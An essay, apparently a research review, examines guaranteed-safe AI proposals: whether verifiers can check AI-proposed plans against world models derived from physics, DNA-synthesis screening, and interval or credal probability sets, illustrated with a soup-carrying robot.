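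Capucci and Myers's ARIA-funded paper gives an idea of how far the theory has come. Their contract rule covers ordinary state machines, partially observed decision processes with chance, and differential equations. Another rule lets a detailed system inherit the certificate of a simpler model that simulates it. But their general construction did not fit the Lyapunov case, so they had to build a separate one. Their worked example for that case is a sequence in which one component feeds the next. They leave practical tools to future work.

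If the substrate succeeds, a verifier could catch a mismatch between an average and a peak, or between a probability and an unweighted list of possibilities. Engineers could also reuse a certified battery model in many robots, but they would still need to recognize that heat matters and find out how much the motor gives off. Ammann separates the *scope* of verification, the kinds of system that people can model formally, from its *scale*, how close verified results come to real deployment. A common language mainly extends the scope.

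### Engineered devices and software

Contracts suit some domains much better than others. They suit engineered devices best, because engineers can change a device until a simple model of it is true. Suppose they add a vent to the robot's compartment, so that each watt of heat warms the battery by 0.2 degrees instead of 2. Even if the motor turned all of its 100 watts into heat, the battery would reach only 55 degrees. The model no longer has to include the motor's efficiency, so an interface that required precision now requires almost none. Omohundro defended provable safety on this ground in an online debate about its limits. He replied to critics that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe.

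Software's state is known exactly, unlike that of any physical device, but software is hard to verify because it can reach so many other systems. A commenter in the same debate accepted that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. He then imagined proving that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in version 5.1.32 of MySQL, a widely used database, on a server somewhere on the internet. The verifier would need the code of every system the program might contact, and the specification would have to cover every way an ordinary request could do damage, including physical damage if, for example, one of those servers schedules the ventilation in an operating theatre.

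A contract could instead require a proof that the database handles every possible request correctly. Nobody would then need to prove anything about the database when verifying a program that sends it requests. Tegmark and Omohundro favour securing infrastructure this way, and note that a requirement such as "nobody gains access without valid credentials" is fairly easy to write formally. This would solve the commenter's problem for each system that somebody rebuilds and verifies. For old systems that remain in use, the program's world model still has to include their bugs or assume that they have none.

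### DNA synthesis and the human body

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines that make DNA to order should refuse to operate without a proof of safety, although biology has neither exact states nor interfaces that engineers chose. Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar example, in which the specification rejects any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accepts sequences with beneficial uses. They describe the required world model in one line, as the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

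Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argues that nobody can build that model in the near term. He thinks precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require physically simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with about two billion atoms. They chose an artificially simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

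Those figures are several years old, but the gap is too large for their age to matter much. Simulating 36 trillion cells for one year means about 10¹⁸ times as much simulated cell life as in 2022, or about 60 doublings. Even if capacity had doubled every three months since then, it would have doubled fewer than 20 times by the end of 2026. The 60 doublings also don't account for the greater complexity of human cells or for everything they exchange with each other.

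Dickson's other point is about the data such a simulation would start from. In 2024, Google scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up 1.4 million petabytes and describe one person at one moment. One of the scientists thought a complete map was unlikely within the next few decades. AI may well shorten that time, since much of the remaining work is correcting errors in the map, but the tissue still has to be cut and scanned. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

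A verifier doesn't need a precise prediction if a coarse model includes every harmful possibility, as the limit on sound pressure showed, so Dickson's argument goes too far in treating full simulation as the only option. But nobody has a comparable limit for DNA, where a small change to a sequence can turn a harmless molecule into a dangerous one or have no effect. A verifier using a coarse model that allowed for every way an unfamiliar sequence might cause disease would reject nearly all such sequences.

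David Manheim agreed that simulating whole bodies is essentially impossible, but objected that nobody needed to make the proposal Dickson was attacking. The useful questions are narrower, such as whether a machine can be made provably unable to synthesise certain pathogens. To answer that, a verifier needs a list of forbidden sequences, a rule for deciding what counts as a match, and a model of the machine. It doesn't need a model of the body, because biologists have already judged the listed pathogens to be harmful.

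A working system of roughly this kind exists, but it includes no proof about the machine itself. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares fragments of each order with a database of hazards. DNA manufacturers and the database's contributors first put their data through a one-way transformation, so the system can find matches without revealing the order or the database. Authorised laboratories can obtain certificates to order hazardous DNA.

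Manheim's reply succeeds against the claim that formal methods can do nothing here. But the narrower guarantee is about the machine's output rather than outcomes, and it rules out only what is on the list instead of everything harmful, as the original specification did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains why the difference matters. Conventional screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, and AI-assisted design can produce sequences that differ from the known ones but keep a dangerous function. A proof that such a sequence matches nothing on the list would be correct, but the hazard would be missing from the model.

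Omohundro has suggested the reverse check, in which a machine makes only sequences that a governing body has reviewed and digitally signed. The machine would then make an unknown hazard only if the reviewers had approved it, and the verifier would only have to prove that the machine checks signatures. This approach is conservative, because every new vaccine or laboratory tool has to wait for approval. Either way, the people who maintain the list supply the biological knowledge, so the safety that the proof provides depends on their judgement.

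### People and institutions

Even when a plan is for a machine, its effects usually depend partly on how people respond. An evacuation alarm can cause a crush at the exit without any physical part failing. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model meant to prevent harm must therefore cover the human social world as well as the physical one, and that this is a daunting research challenge.

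Worden thinks that theories of social behaviour generally fail on three points where those of natural science do well. Physicists can say fairly precisely where a theory applies, as with Newton's mechanics at speeds far below that of light. Their theories explain large amounts of data from a few assumptions. With some exceptions, such as chaotic systems, they also predict what will happen and how uncertain the prediction is. Worden offers no measurements to support his broad judgement of social theories, and it fits some questions better than others, since the flow of a crowd through a door is easier to predict than the decision of one person in it.

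The lack of clear limits is probably the most serious of the three for a verifier. An engineer who knows that a battery model holds between 0 and 60 degrees can write those limits into a contract and measure the temperature. Nobody can give similar limits for a theory of how people respond to warnings, so there is nothing to write into the contract or check with a sensor.

Worden suggests using theories that allow for a broad range of outcomes, which he accepts would make the checker reject more actions. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise propose listing people's possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. The interfaces remain a problem under either approach. The battery's contract guarantees the 26-volt maximum that the motor's contract assumes, but nobody has guaranteed the soup robot's assumption that a person will move by no more than 0.4 metres. The robot may also change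 how people behave. Staff who have watched it pass safely a hundred times may stop stepping aside, or reach over the pot to get to a door.

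## Can a world model be derived from the laws of physics?

The person in the corridor, the robot and the soup all obey the same laws of physics, but engineers need very different models for them. Some researchers hope to prove that each of these simpler models follows from those laws. If an engineer left the heat from the robot's motor out of a model, the proof would fail, because the laws imply that the motor gives off heat.

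Dalrymple and colleagues call deriving a world model from the laws of physics "very ambitious" and place such a model at Level 4 of their scale. They acknowledge that physics is unfinished but argue that its best theories are completely accurate within certain limits. The safety specification would require the system to stay within those limits, so the verifier would reject any plan that might take the system outside them.

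### The case for known laws

The physicist Sean Carroll makes the main supporting argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), which concerns the Core Theory. This theory combines general relativity with the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it describes what happens up to a certain energy and accounts for any finer detail with a few measured numbers. Carroll argues that the range in which such a theory applies follows from the theory itself, so physicists can trust it throughout that range once experiments have confirmed it there. Experiments have reached about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. The Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have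 tested these equations far more accurately than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

Effective theories also explain why a model can leave out some details. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out that Newton accounted for planetary orbits without knowing what was inside the planets. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) notes that nobody needs quantum gravity to describe a cup of tea.

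*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Carroll's argument largely answers this, because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, a century after Einstein replaced it. A new theory could still differ from the old one by less than the experiments can detect, so a careful proof would allow for an error of that size.

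Tegmark and Omohundro want to put this knowledge into a form a verifier can use. They note that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system. The task is then to bound the error of each approximation and translate it into a bound on how the system behaves. They suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use, but list this as an open challenge problem. Omohundro has since added that each engineering field has its own equations and design rules, which engineers have grounded in physics. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, could store these models along with the proofs that connect them.

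In the mailing-list post *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) offered to write a guide to how physics and experimental data combine in engineering models. Jobst Heitzig replied that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a guarantee about a model guarantees. A Level 4 model would answer much of this objection because it would come with a proof that it leaves out nothing the fundamental laws allow.

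### From particles to devices

Physicists could prove soundness one level at a time. Let F₀, F₁ and F₂ be the rules of three models, from the most detailed to the simplest, and let α₁ and α₂ translate each level into the next. For any fixed action, if

α₁(F₀(x)) ⊆ F₁(α₁(x)) and α₂(F₁(y)) ⊆ F₂(α₂(y)),

then

α₂(α₁(F₀(x))) ⊆ F₂(α₂(α₁(x))).

Two sound steps in the derivation combine into one sound step, and a single proof about water would work for every plan that involves water. But if one step is unproved, none of the simpler models after it has a proved connection to the laws of physics.

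| Step | What the simpler model leaves out | What a proof of soundness must bound |
|---|---|---|
| Particles to nuclei | Quarks and gluons | Errors in the masses and forces of nuclei |
| Nuclei to chemistry | The inner structure of nuclei | Its effect on the electrons around them |
| Chemistry to materials | Individual atoms | Variation in strength, viscosity and other bulk properties |
| Materials to devices | Small defects and weak influences between parts | Wear, breakage and unplanned interactions |

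Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton fairly well from the theory of quarks and gluons, the particles inside it. An oxygen nucleus, with 16 protons and neutrons, is far harder to calculate. A verifier can skip this step because, for most of chemistry, a nucleus is little more than a heavy charged point, and physicists can measure its mass and charge. Even the Standard Model needs about 27 measured numbers before it can predict anything, according to *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026).

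Physicists also know the laws for electrons and nuclei extremely well. Two very different measurements of the constant that sets the strength of electric forces agree to about one part in a hundred million. But chemists have to approximate the equations for all but the simplest systems, and small errors in energy can matter a great deal. The rate of a chemical reaction is roughly proportional to

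e^(−E/kT),

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If the barrier is 1 electronvolt, a 5 percent error in E changes the predicted rate about sevenfold at room temperature. If that reaction heats the robot's battery, the verifier has to assume the fastest rate in the range and may reject a safe plan.

Five litres of soup contain roughly 10²⁶ molecules, but a fluid model replaces them with quantities such as density, velocity and temperature at each point. The laws of motion permit extremely unlikely arrangements in which the molecules happen to push the same way and the soup leaps out of the pot. Even in principle, a fluid model that rules this out can't be a strictly sound abstraction. It can only be sound with very high probability, which requires an assumption about how likely each arrangement is.

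Physicists usually assume molecular chaos, meaning that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are unrelated. In 2024, Omohundro acknowledged that nobody could yet justify this assumption formally in general, although experiments support it very well. He proposed adding it to the formal model as an axiom. Mathematicians have since derived fluid equations from the collisions of idealised hard spheres in a very thin gas, but that derivation doesn't cover dense liquids such as soup.

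The fluid equations have limits too. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of flowing liquids, can break down in finite time under a suitable external force. A quantity in the equations then becomes infinite, which cannot happen in real soup. A proof of soundness would have to show that no accepted plan brings the soup close to such a state.

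For devices, Omohundro points to a mechanical engineering handbook that contains equations for gears, springs and seals, along with tables of measured values such as the fatigue load of ball bearings. A proof would have to derive those values or include their uncertainty. It would also have to rule out influences that the device's model ignores. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells. The usual digital model of a memory chip, in which cells don't affect each other, is therefore not a sound abstraction of the electronics.

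### The argument about freezing water

In an online debate about provable safety, Omohundro started a long argument by claiming that people now have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics. Oliver Habryka, who runs the website that hosted the debate, said he would bet that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. He added that this would be hard to prove, because working out quantum field theory's predictions for everyday things takes far too much computation.

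The physicist Steven Byrnes sided with Omohundro. He granted that nobody can simulate a transistor directly from the Standard Model, but argued that physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to quantum chemistry, and how that reduces to the mechanics of fluids and solids. Each step loses some accuracy, but physicists know what they have left out and can check it with a more accurate calculation. For example, they leave out the gravity between individual molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because they know it is negligible. By a rough estimate, the gravitational energy between two neighbouring water molecules is about 10³² times smaller than the energy of the hydrogen bond between them.

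Habryka replied that ruling out one particular effect is much easier than ruling out everything that might matter. In the textbooks and papers he had seen, people used different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and had no good general method for getting from one level of description to the next. Mostly they measure the higher level directly, which gives smaller errors than deriving it from the lower one. They also over-engineer devices to suppress effects they can't model. He imagined that a highly educated person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze "would really have no idea" how it freezes under pressure, where it forms unusual kinds of ice such as ice VII. Habryka expected this difficulty in predicting higher-level behaviour from basic physics to make formal verification fail.

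Byrnes then narrowed his claim. He still held that a computer with unlimited processing power could run the Standard Model without approximations and get the right freezing point, but he said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification.

The argument had treated three claims as one: that the known laws are complete, that people can compute their consequences, and that people can prove how far off a computation might be. Byrnes has the better case on completeness, at least for ordinary conditions on Earth. Habryka mentioned cosmic rays, some of which exceed the energies that physicists have tested in accelerators. Omohundro answered that most are far weaker and that an attacker could hardly produce the strongest ones. Even if a specification keeps the robot within the tested range, cosmic rays can still reach it, so the model would need to allow for them.

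Wilczek is very confident about the laws of physics, but his *Future Summary* supports Habryka's point about computing their consequences. Wilczek notes that in practice physicists can deduce quantitative consequences directly from the laws only "in special, simple cases".

A calculation can be accurate without a proof of how accurate it is. Byrnes mentioned the band gap of a semiconductor, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. For decades, the main method of calculating it from first principles gave values that were too small. Byrnes took this as evidence that researchers were not adjusting their results to fit. They could tell the values were too small by comparing them with measurements. For a material that nobody has measured, a verifier would need a proved limit on the error.

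Many useful theories have no such limit because nobody derived them from a finer theory. *Emergence* (2025), a review of how large-scale behaviour arises from small parts, explains that physicists sometimes obtain an effective theory by mathematically removing the fine detail from a known one, and sometimes write it down from symmetry and observed behaviour. A theory made the second way may predict very well, but that does not prove it is a sound abstraction.

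### What the calculations cost

davidad's plan would leave out particle physics and model only quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected that this is still far too much. Chemists can't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei can take days on hundreds of processor cores for a cube one nanometre across. Such a cube of water holds about 33 molecules, and five litres of soup would fill 5 × 10²⁴ of these cubes.

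A chemist could calculate the soup's viscosity by simulating only a small sample, then put it into the fluid equations. But even the sample is too large to simulate exactly. A full quantum description of n particles takes 2ⁿ numbers even if each particle has only two possible states. The roughly 330 electrons in a cubic nanometre of water would need about 10⁹⁹ numbers, so chemists have to approximate.

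Another commenter expected a specialised AI system to solve the problem, much as AlphaFold did for predicting the shapes of proteins. By 2026 this has partly happened. Neural networks trained on quantum calculations can now predict the forces between atoms in a small fraction of the time those calculations take, so the objection about computing time has weakened. But the networks also learn the errors in the calculations, and developers usually judge them by their average error on test cases, whereas a verifier needs an upper bound on the error.

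Omohundro's answer to the cost is that a verifier can often use a law without simulating anything. For a weight on a spring, conservation of energy limits how far it can ever swing. The same law limits how hard the soup robot can hit someone. If the robot and the pot have a mass of 40 kilograms and move at half a metre per second, their kinetic energy is

½ × 40 × 0.5² = 5 joules.

Their motion can therefore contribute at most 5 joules to a collision, whatever they are made of. The verifier can establish this bound without a chain of proofs through chemistry and materials. Burns are harder to rule out this way. If the battery stores 500 watt-hours, or 1.8 million joules, conservation of energy allows all of it to turn into heat at once, enough to bring five litres of water from 20 degrees to the boil. The verifier needs a model of the battery's chemistry to show that it won't catch fire.

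### Measurements that no law supplies

Even with perfect laws and unlimited computing power, a verifier would still need to know the state of the world at the start of the plan. The laws determine how a situation changes, but the verifier can't tell from them alone whether a pot is filled to the rim or half full.

Suppose that the robot carries a glass pot and that the hot soup puts the glass under stress. A standard formula from fracture mechanics gives the approximate depth at which a scratch makes the glass break:

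a = (K/σ)²/π.

Here σ is the stress and K is the toughness. For ordinary glass, K is about 0.75 megapascals times the square root of a metre. At a stress of 30 megapascals, the critical depth is 0.2 millimetres. Only an inspection can show whether this pot has a scratch that deep.

The inspection only needs to reliably find every scratch deeper than 0.1 millimetres. The verifier can then assume that the glass has a scratch of that depth in the worst place. By the same formula, the pot would still withstand 42 megapascals, so the plan passes with a margin. This works because engineers already know that scratches matter. A model built up from atoms would include every scratch automatically, but somebody would still have to decide which features of those atoms to measure.

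### How much physics is in Lean?

Much of the work on formalising physics uses Lean, a proof assistant for writing definitions and proofs as code. Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, contained 289,120 theorems in September 2026, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. Its much younger physics counterpart, Physlib, covers basic material in areas such as electromagnetism and parts of quantum information, quantum field theory and string theory. Other projects have formalised parts of special relativity, thermodynamics and chemical physics. One of the more advanced results is a construction of a free scalar field in four dimensions, which describes particles that never interact. Atoms cannot form without interactions, so formalising the physics of water would take much more work.

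Formalisation has already caught mistakes, including one in a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper, which gave a condition for stability that missed some edge cases.

Physlib has no single set of axioms from which everything follows. Each contributor can start from whichever equations suit the problem and prove what follows from them, and others can later prove that a more fundamental theory leads to those equations. This makes useful results easier to get early, but a Level 4 world model depends on those later proofs. Krippendorf and colleagues also advise against adding physical assumptions to Lean as axioms, which is how Omohundro proposed to treat molecular chaos. If two axioms contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything. They recommend stating such an assumption as a condition of each theorem that relies on it.

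AI systems now write Lean proofs very well, so the amount of formalised physics could grow quickly. They are less reliable at choosing definitions, and Lean can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. *Lean4Physics* (2025), which builds a library for college-level physics, notes that the basic concepts of physics come mainly from experiments, while those of mathematics come from definitions. Its library therefore begins with a system of units.

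*FormalScience* (2026) gives examples of AI-written physics that Lean accepts although its meaning has drifted from what was intended. One theorem is about quantum operators, but the code treats them as ordinary complex numbers, so the order of multiplication no longer matters. Another is supposed to define potential energy through an integral, but the code omits the integral, leaving little to prove except that subtracting zero changes nothing.

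In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons without any matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof does not show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the mass gap), or compute any measurable quantity. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a proof for a theory that includes quarks.

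*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that their committee of outside experts has checked the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. In November they released OpenAI's remaining material without assessing it. A computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, but it was harder to decide whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A world model derived from physics would need similar checks on its definitions of every material and device, in addition to the proofs that connect them.

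## Can explicit uncertainty make up for missing precision?

Nobody can yet derive a model of soup, batteries and people from the laws of physics, so engineers will have to check plans with models that are wrong in places they cannot pinpoint. davidad's central hope is to check each plan against a whole set of models and accept it only if it is safe in every one. If one of the models is close to reality, the plan should be safe in reality too. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows the world model to be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.

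### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The simplest way to build such a set is to replace each probability with a range. An interval Markov chain has a lowest and a highest value for the probability of each move between states. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a guarantee must hold for every chain whose probabilities lie within these ranges. An interval Markov decision process adds a choice of actions. PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, accepts such ranges directly. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives the example of a move that succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 and otherwise leaves the system's state unchanged.

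The verifier finds the worst case by giving every outcome its lowest permitted probability and then distributing the remainder, starting with the most harmful outcome. Suppose one step of the soup robot's plan can end in a burn (0.1 to 1 percent), a spill on the floor (0.5 to 5 percent) or neither (90 to 99.4 percent). The lowest values add up to 90.6 percent. Of the remaining 9.4 percentage points, the verifier adds 0.9 to the burn and 4.5 to the spill, bringing both to their upper limits, and adds the last 4 to "neither". It repeats this for every state, working backwards from the end of the plan.

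If the plan has 50 steps and the chance of a burn at each step is p, the risk over the whole plan is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

If p is between 0.1 and 1 percent, the risk is between 4.9 and 39.5 percent. The plan therefore fails a specification that caps the risk at 10 percent, even though its risk is only 4.9 percent if the true value of p is 0.1 percent.

| Highest chance of a burn per step | Worst-case risk over 50 steps | Verdict with a 10% cap |
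|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | Accept |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | Accept |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | Reject |
| 1% | 39.5% | Reject |

The plan passes only if the engineer can lower the top of the range to 0.21 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, supporting an upper limit of 1 percent takes about 300 independent test steps without a burn, and supporting 0.21 percent takes about 1,400. The engineer can therefore use the range to work out how much precision is missing and how much testing would supply it.

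Using ranges instead of exact probabilities makes the check only slightly harder. According to *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, the time to check a standard class of probabilistic requirements on interval Markov decision processes grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The number of states is still the main obstacle.

Separate ranges cannot express how probabilities are related. An engineer might not know how likely spills and burns are, but might know that at most one spill in ten leads to a burn. If spills happen in at most 5 percent of steps, burns then happen in at most 0.5 percent, and the worst-case risk falls from 39.5 to 22.2 percent. A credal set can include such relationships because it is a set of whole probability distributions. It is usually convex, so any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it. If the set has corners, the highest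 probability of harm in a single step occurs at one of them, so the verifier only has to check the corners.

davidad's early plan called for "infra-Bayesian" world models. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel about how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. Each hypothesis is roughly a set of distributions, and the agent judges an action by its worst case within the set. davidad explains in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets, which mathematicians have reinvented many times under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". A more ambitious branch, infra-Bayesian physicalism, treats the agent as part of the physical world it reasons about. He expects that policies based on it would fail conservative safety requirements, and that it would probably take more computation.

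### A fixed unknown or a changing one

A range of 0.1 to 1 percent can mean that the chance of a burn is one fixed number that nobody knows, or that it changes from step to step. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the first static uncertainty and the second dynamic uncertainty. Both give the same worst case for the 50-step plan, because 1 percent is the worst value at every step.

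They can also give different answers. Suppose a worn wheel makes the robot swerve in 1 percent of steps, and nobody knows how often it swerves left and how often right. One person stands on the left for the first 25 steps, another stands on the right for the last 25, and the robot burns a person if it swerves towards them. If the wheel's bias is fixed, the risk that someone is burned is highest when all swerves go the same way, which endangers only one person, and it is then 22.2 percent. If the bias can change, all swerves may go left in the first half and right in the second, which raises the risk to 39.5 percent.

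An interval model gives 39.5 percent even for a fixed bias, because it treats the two halves of the corridor as different states with unrelated ranges. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) calls this independence between states and actions rectangularity. It lets a verifier work through a plan one step at a time, but the model then omits the fact that both halves involve the same wheel. The survey also cites proofs that, under rectangularity, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same answer for many common problems.

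The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in whether the robot can learn from past steps. If the failure rate is fixed, 1,400 steps without a burn are good evidence about the next 50. If the rate can take any value in the range at any moment, those 1,400 steps are no evidence about the next one, and the range never narrows.

### Wide enough and narrow enough

A commenter under davidad's post summarised what the set of models has to achieve. For every harmful plan, at least one model in the set must show the harm. At the same time, some useful plans must be safe in all of the models. If M is the set and c is the permitted risk, the verifier accepts a plan when

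the largest value of P(harm | plan, m), over all models m in M, is at most c.

Adding models to M makes it easier to catch harmful plans and harder for useful ones to pass.

In the commenter's thought experiment, an AI must put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate, without causing any other large-scale effect. People would build a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates, and interpret it as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". If an AI proposes a plan with a hidden harm, at least one model in the set should show that harm at a level people can understand. The models must also include enough ordinary probability that a plan doesn't have to be safe under every conceivable arrangement of molecules, such as one in which the soup leaps out of the pot by itself.

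The set of models can expose a harmful plan without including the true model, as long as it includes one that is at least as pessimistic about that plan. For example, a model in which the pot is always full to the rim can stand in for a world where it is half full. But an AI may propose millions of plans that could fail in different ways, and for each harmful plan, the set needs a model that is pessimistic enough about it.

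Widening the ranges helps only with quantities that the model already contains. However wide an engineer makes the range for the battery's temperature, the model still won't include a liquid that can spill. The engineer could cover the spill and every other omission by adding a catch-all that allows anything to happen at each step with a probability of up to ε. However, a 50-step plan with a 10 percent cap on risk then fails the check if ε is above 0.21 percent, even if the rest of the model is perfectly safe. To choose ε, the engineer would have to estimate how often models of this kind leave out something important, and the model contains no information about that.

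The commenter thought that much of the plan's difficulty lay in finding sets that meet both conditions, and that if such sets exist, a toy example should be able to demonstrate the idea. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had this on his list. Two years later, a reviewer's main concern about the plan was still the lack of prototypes, and they would have welcomed one for a simple video game. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists imprecise probabilistic models among the kinds of system that the ARIA programme wants to make verifiable.

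### The robot factory

A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* argued that no useful, ambitious plan would pass verification. They found it implausible that anyone could build and run a robot factory that this approach proves safe, and thought such a factory was about the least AI systems would have to manage to be useful. They also asked how the approach would deal with household robots or software that people run on their own computers.

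Another commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw in the world's software. Someone replied that it would not, because the verifier could reject any action that might exploit such a flaw unless the model rules out that possibility with high confidence. If developers also penalise these actions during training, the AI should learn to propose simpler plans that are easier to verify. davidad's design includes a verified simulator for this purpose, which exposes the AI during training to the worst outcomes its models allow.

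The reply explains how the verifier could stay safe without a complete model, but it does not show that any plan for a factory would pass. The person who gave it conceded that nobody knows how much people could ask an AI to do under this rule.

The strength of the objection depends on what the factory's certificate has to cover. To protect people inside, engineers can fence off the machines and cut the power whenever a gate opens. The model of each machine can then be very vague, because even the machine's worst behaviour harms nobody. But the robots the factory makes will leave the building. To certify that they will never hurt anyone, the verifier would need a set of models that covers every home they might enter, and with a set that broad the verifier might reject every design.

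### People and the do-nothing baseline

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to list people's possible behaviours partly because a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. With several people present, the verifier has to check every combination of their behaviours. If four people in a kitchen have six possible behaviours each, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and many more if people can switch between behaviours.

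This kind of check treats bystanders as opponents. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point about probability ranges, which turn verification into something close to a game against the environment. The verifier searches for the worst combination, which could be a cook blocking the robot's way forward just as a porter blocks its way back. Worst-case assumptions about the car in front are workable for the following-distance rule because a driver can always leave a larger gap, but a robot in a narrow corridor often can't. The modeller can relax these assumptions by adding a limit, such as that somebody steps into the robot's path on at most 1 percent of trips. The result is a credal set, but the 1 percent has to come from observing people.

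People also burn themselves on stoves and kettles without any robot nearby. If the specification capped the total risk of burns in the kitchen, the verifier might have to reject every plan, including one that leaves the robot switched off. Dalrymple avoids this by comparing against an idle robot, and Ammann keeps such a baseline in the 2026 thesis. Davidad's early plan would similarly have scored only the difference made by the AI's own actions for an initial period after deployment.

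Comparing a plan with a baseline can also reduce the precision that a model needs. Suppose the daily risk of a burn without the robot is between 1 and 20 in 10,000, and the robot adds 0.5 in 10,000 in every model. If the verifier compares the two cases within each model, the unknown background risk cancels and the added risk is always 0.5 in 10,000. If it instead subtracts the lowest background risk from the highest total across models, it gets 19.5 in 10,000 and rejects a plan that adds very little danger.

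Subtracting risks is weaker than Dalrymple's rule. If a robot causes one burn a year and prevents another by keeping a child away from the stove, the total stays the same and the difference is zero. Dalrymple's rule still counts the first burn, because that person would otherwise have been unhurt. This is fairer to the victim, but it takes a more detailed model than comparing totals does, because the model must predict what would otherwise have happened to each person.

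### Weighing theories by the evidence

In a credal set, a far-fetched model counts as much as a well-supported one. The Bayesian alternative gives each model a weight that rises when the model predicts new data well and falls when it predicts them badly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such weights to derive upper bounds on the true probability of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

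They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the member who is right. If everyone defers to the most pessimistic member, the estimate of risk is never too low, but one member with an implausible theory can block every action. Their bounds therefore favour theories that are both pessimistic and plausible.

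Suppose the data give 90 percent weight to a theory in which each step of the 50-step plan has a 0.1 percent chance of a burn, and 10 percent weight to a theory in which that chance is 1 percent. A verifier could use these weights to reach a verdict in several ways.

| Method | Estimated risk | Verdict with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both theories | 8.3% | Accept |
| Use the theory with the largest product of weight and risk | 4.9% | Accept |
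| Use the most pessimistic plausible theory, with α = 0.2 | 4.9% | Accept |
| Use the most pessimistic plausible theory, with α = 0.05 | 39.5% | Reject |

The number α determines which theories count as plausible. The verifier ranks the theories from most to least likely and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The less likely theory has 10 percent of the total weight, so the verifier keeps it if α is 0.05 and drops it if α is 0.2. If that theory is true, only the last method gives the right verdict.

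Bengio and colleagues prove that the product method eventually gives a valid upper limit if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, but the proof does not establish how much data is enough. The method based on plausible theories also works for data that depend on earlier events or shift over time. Its limit holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ times the weight the true theory had before any data arrived.

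This condition can require a tiny α. Bengio and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 theories, all with equal starting weights. A 95 percent guarantee therefore requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

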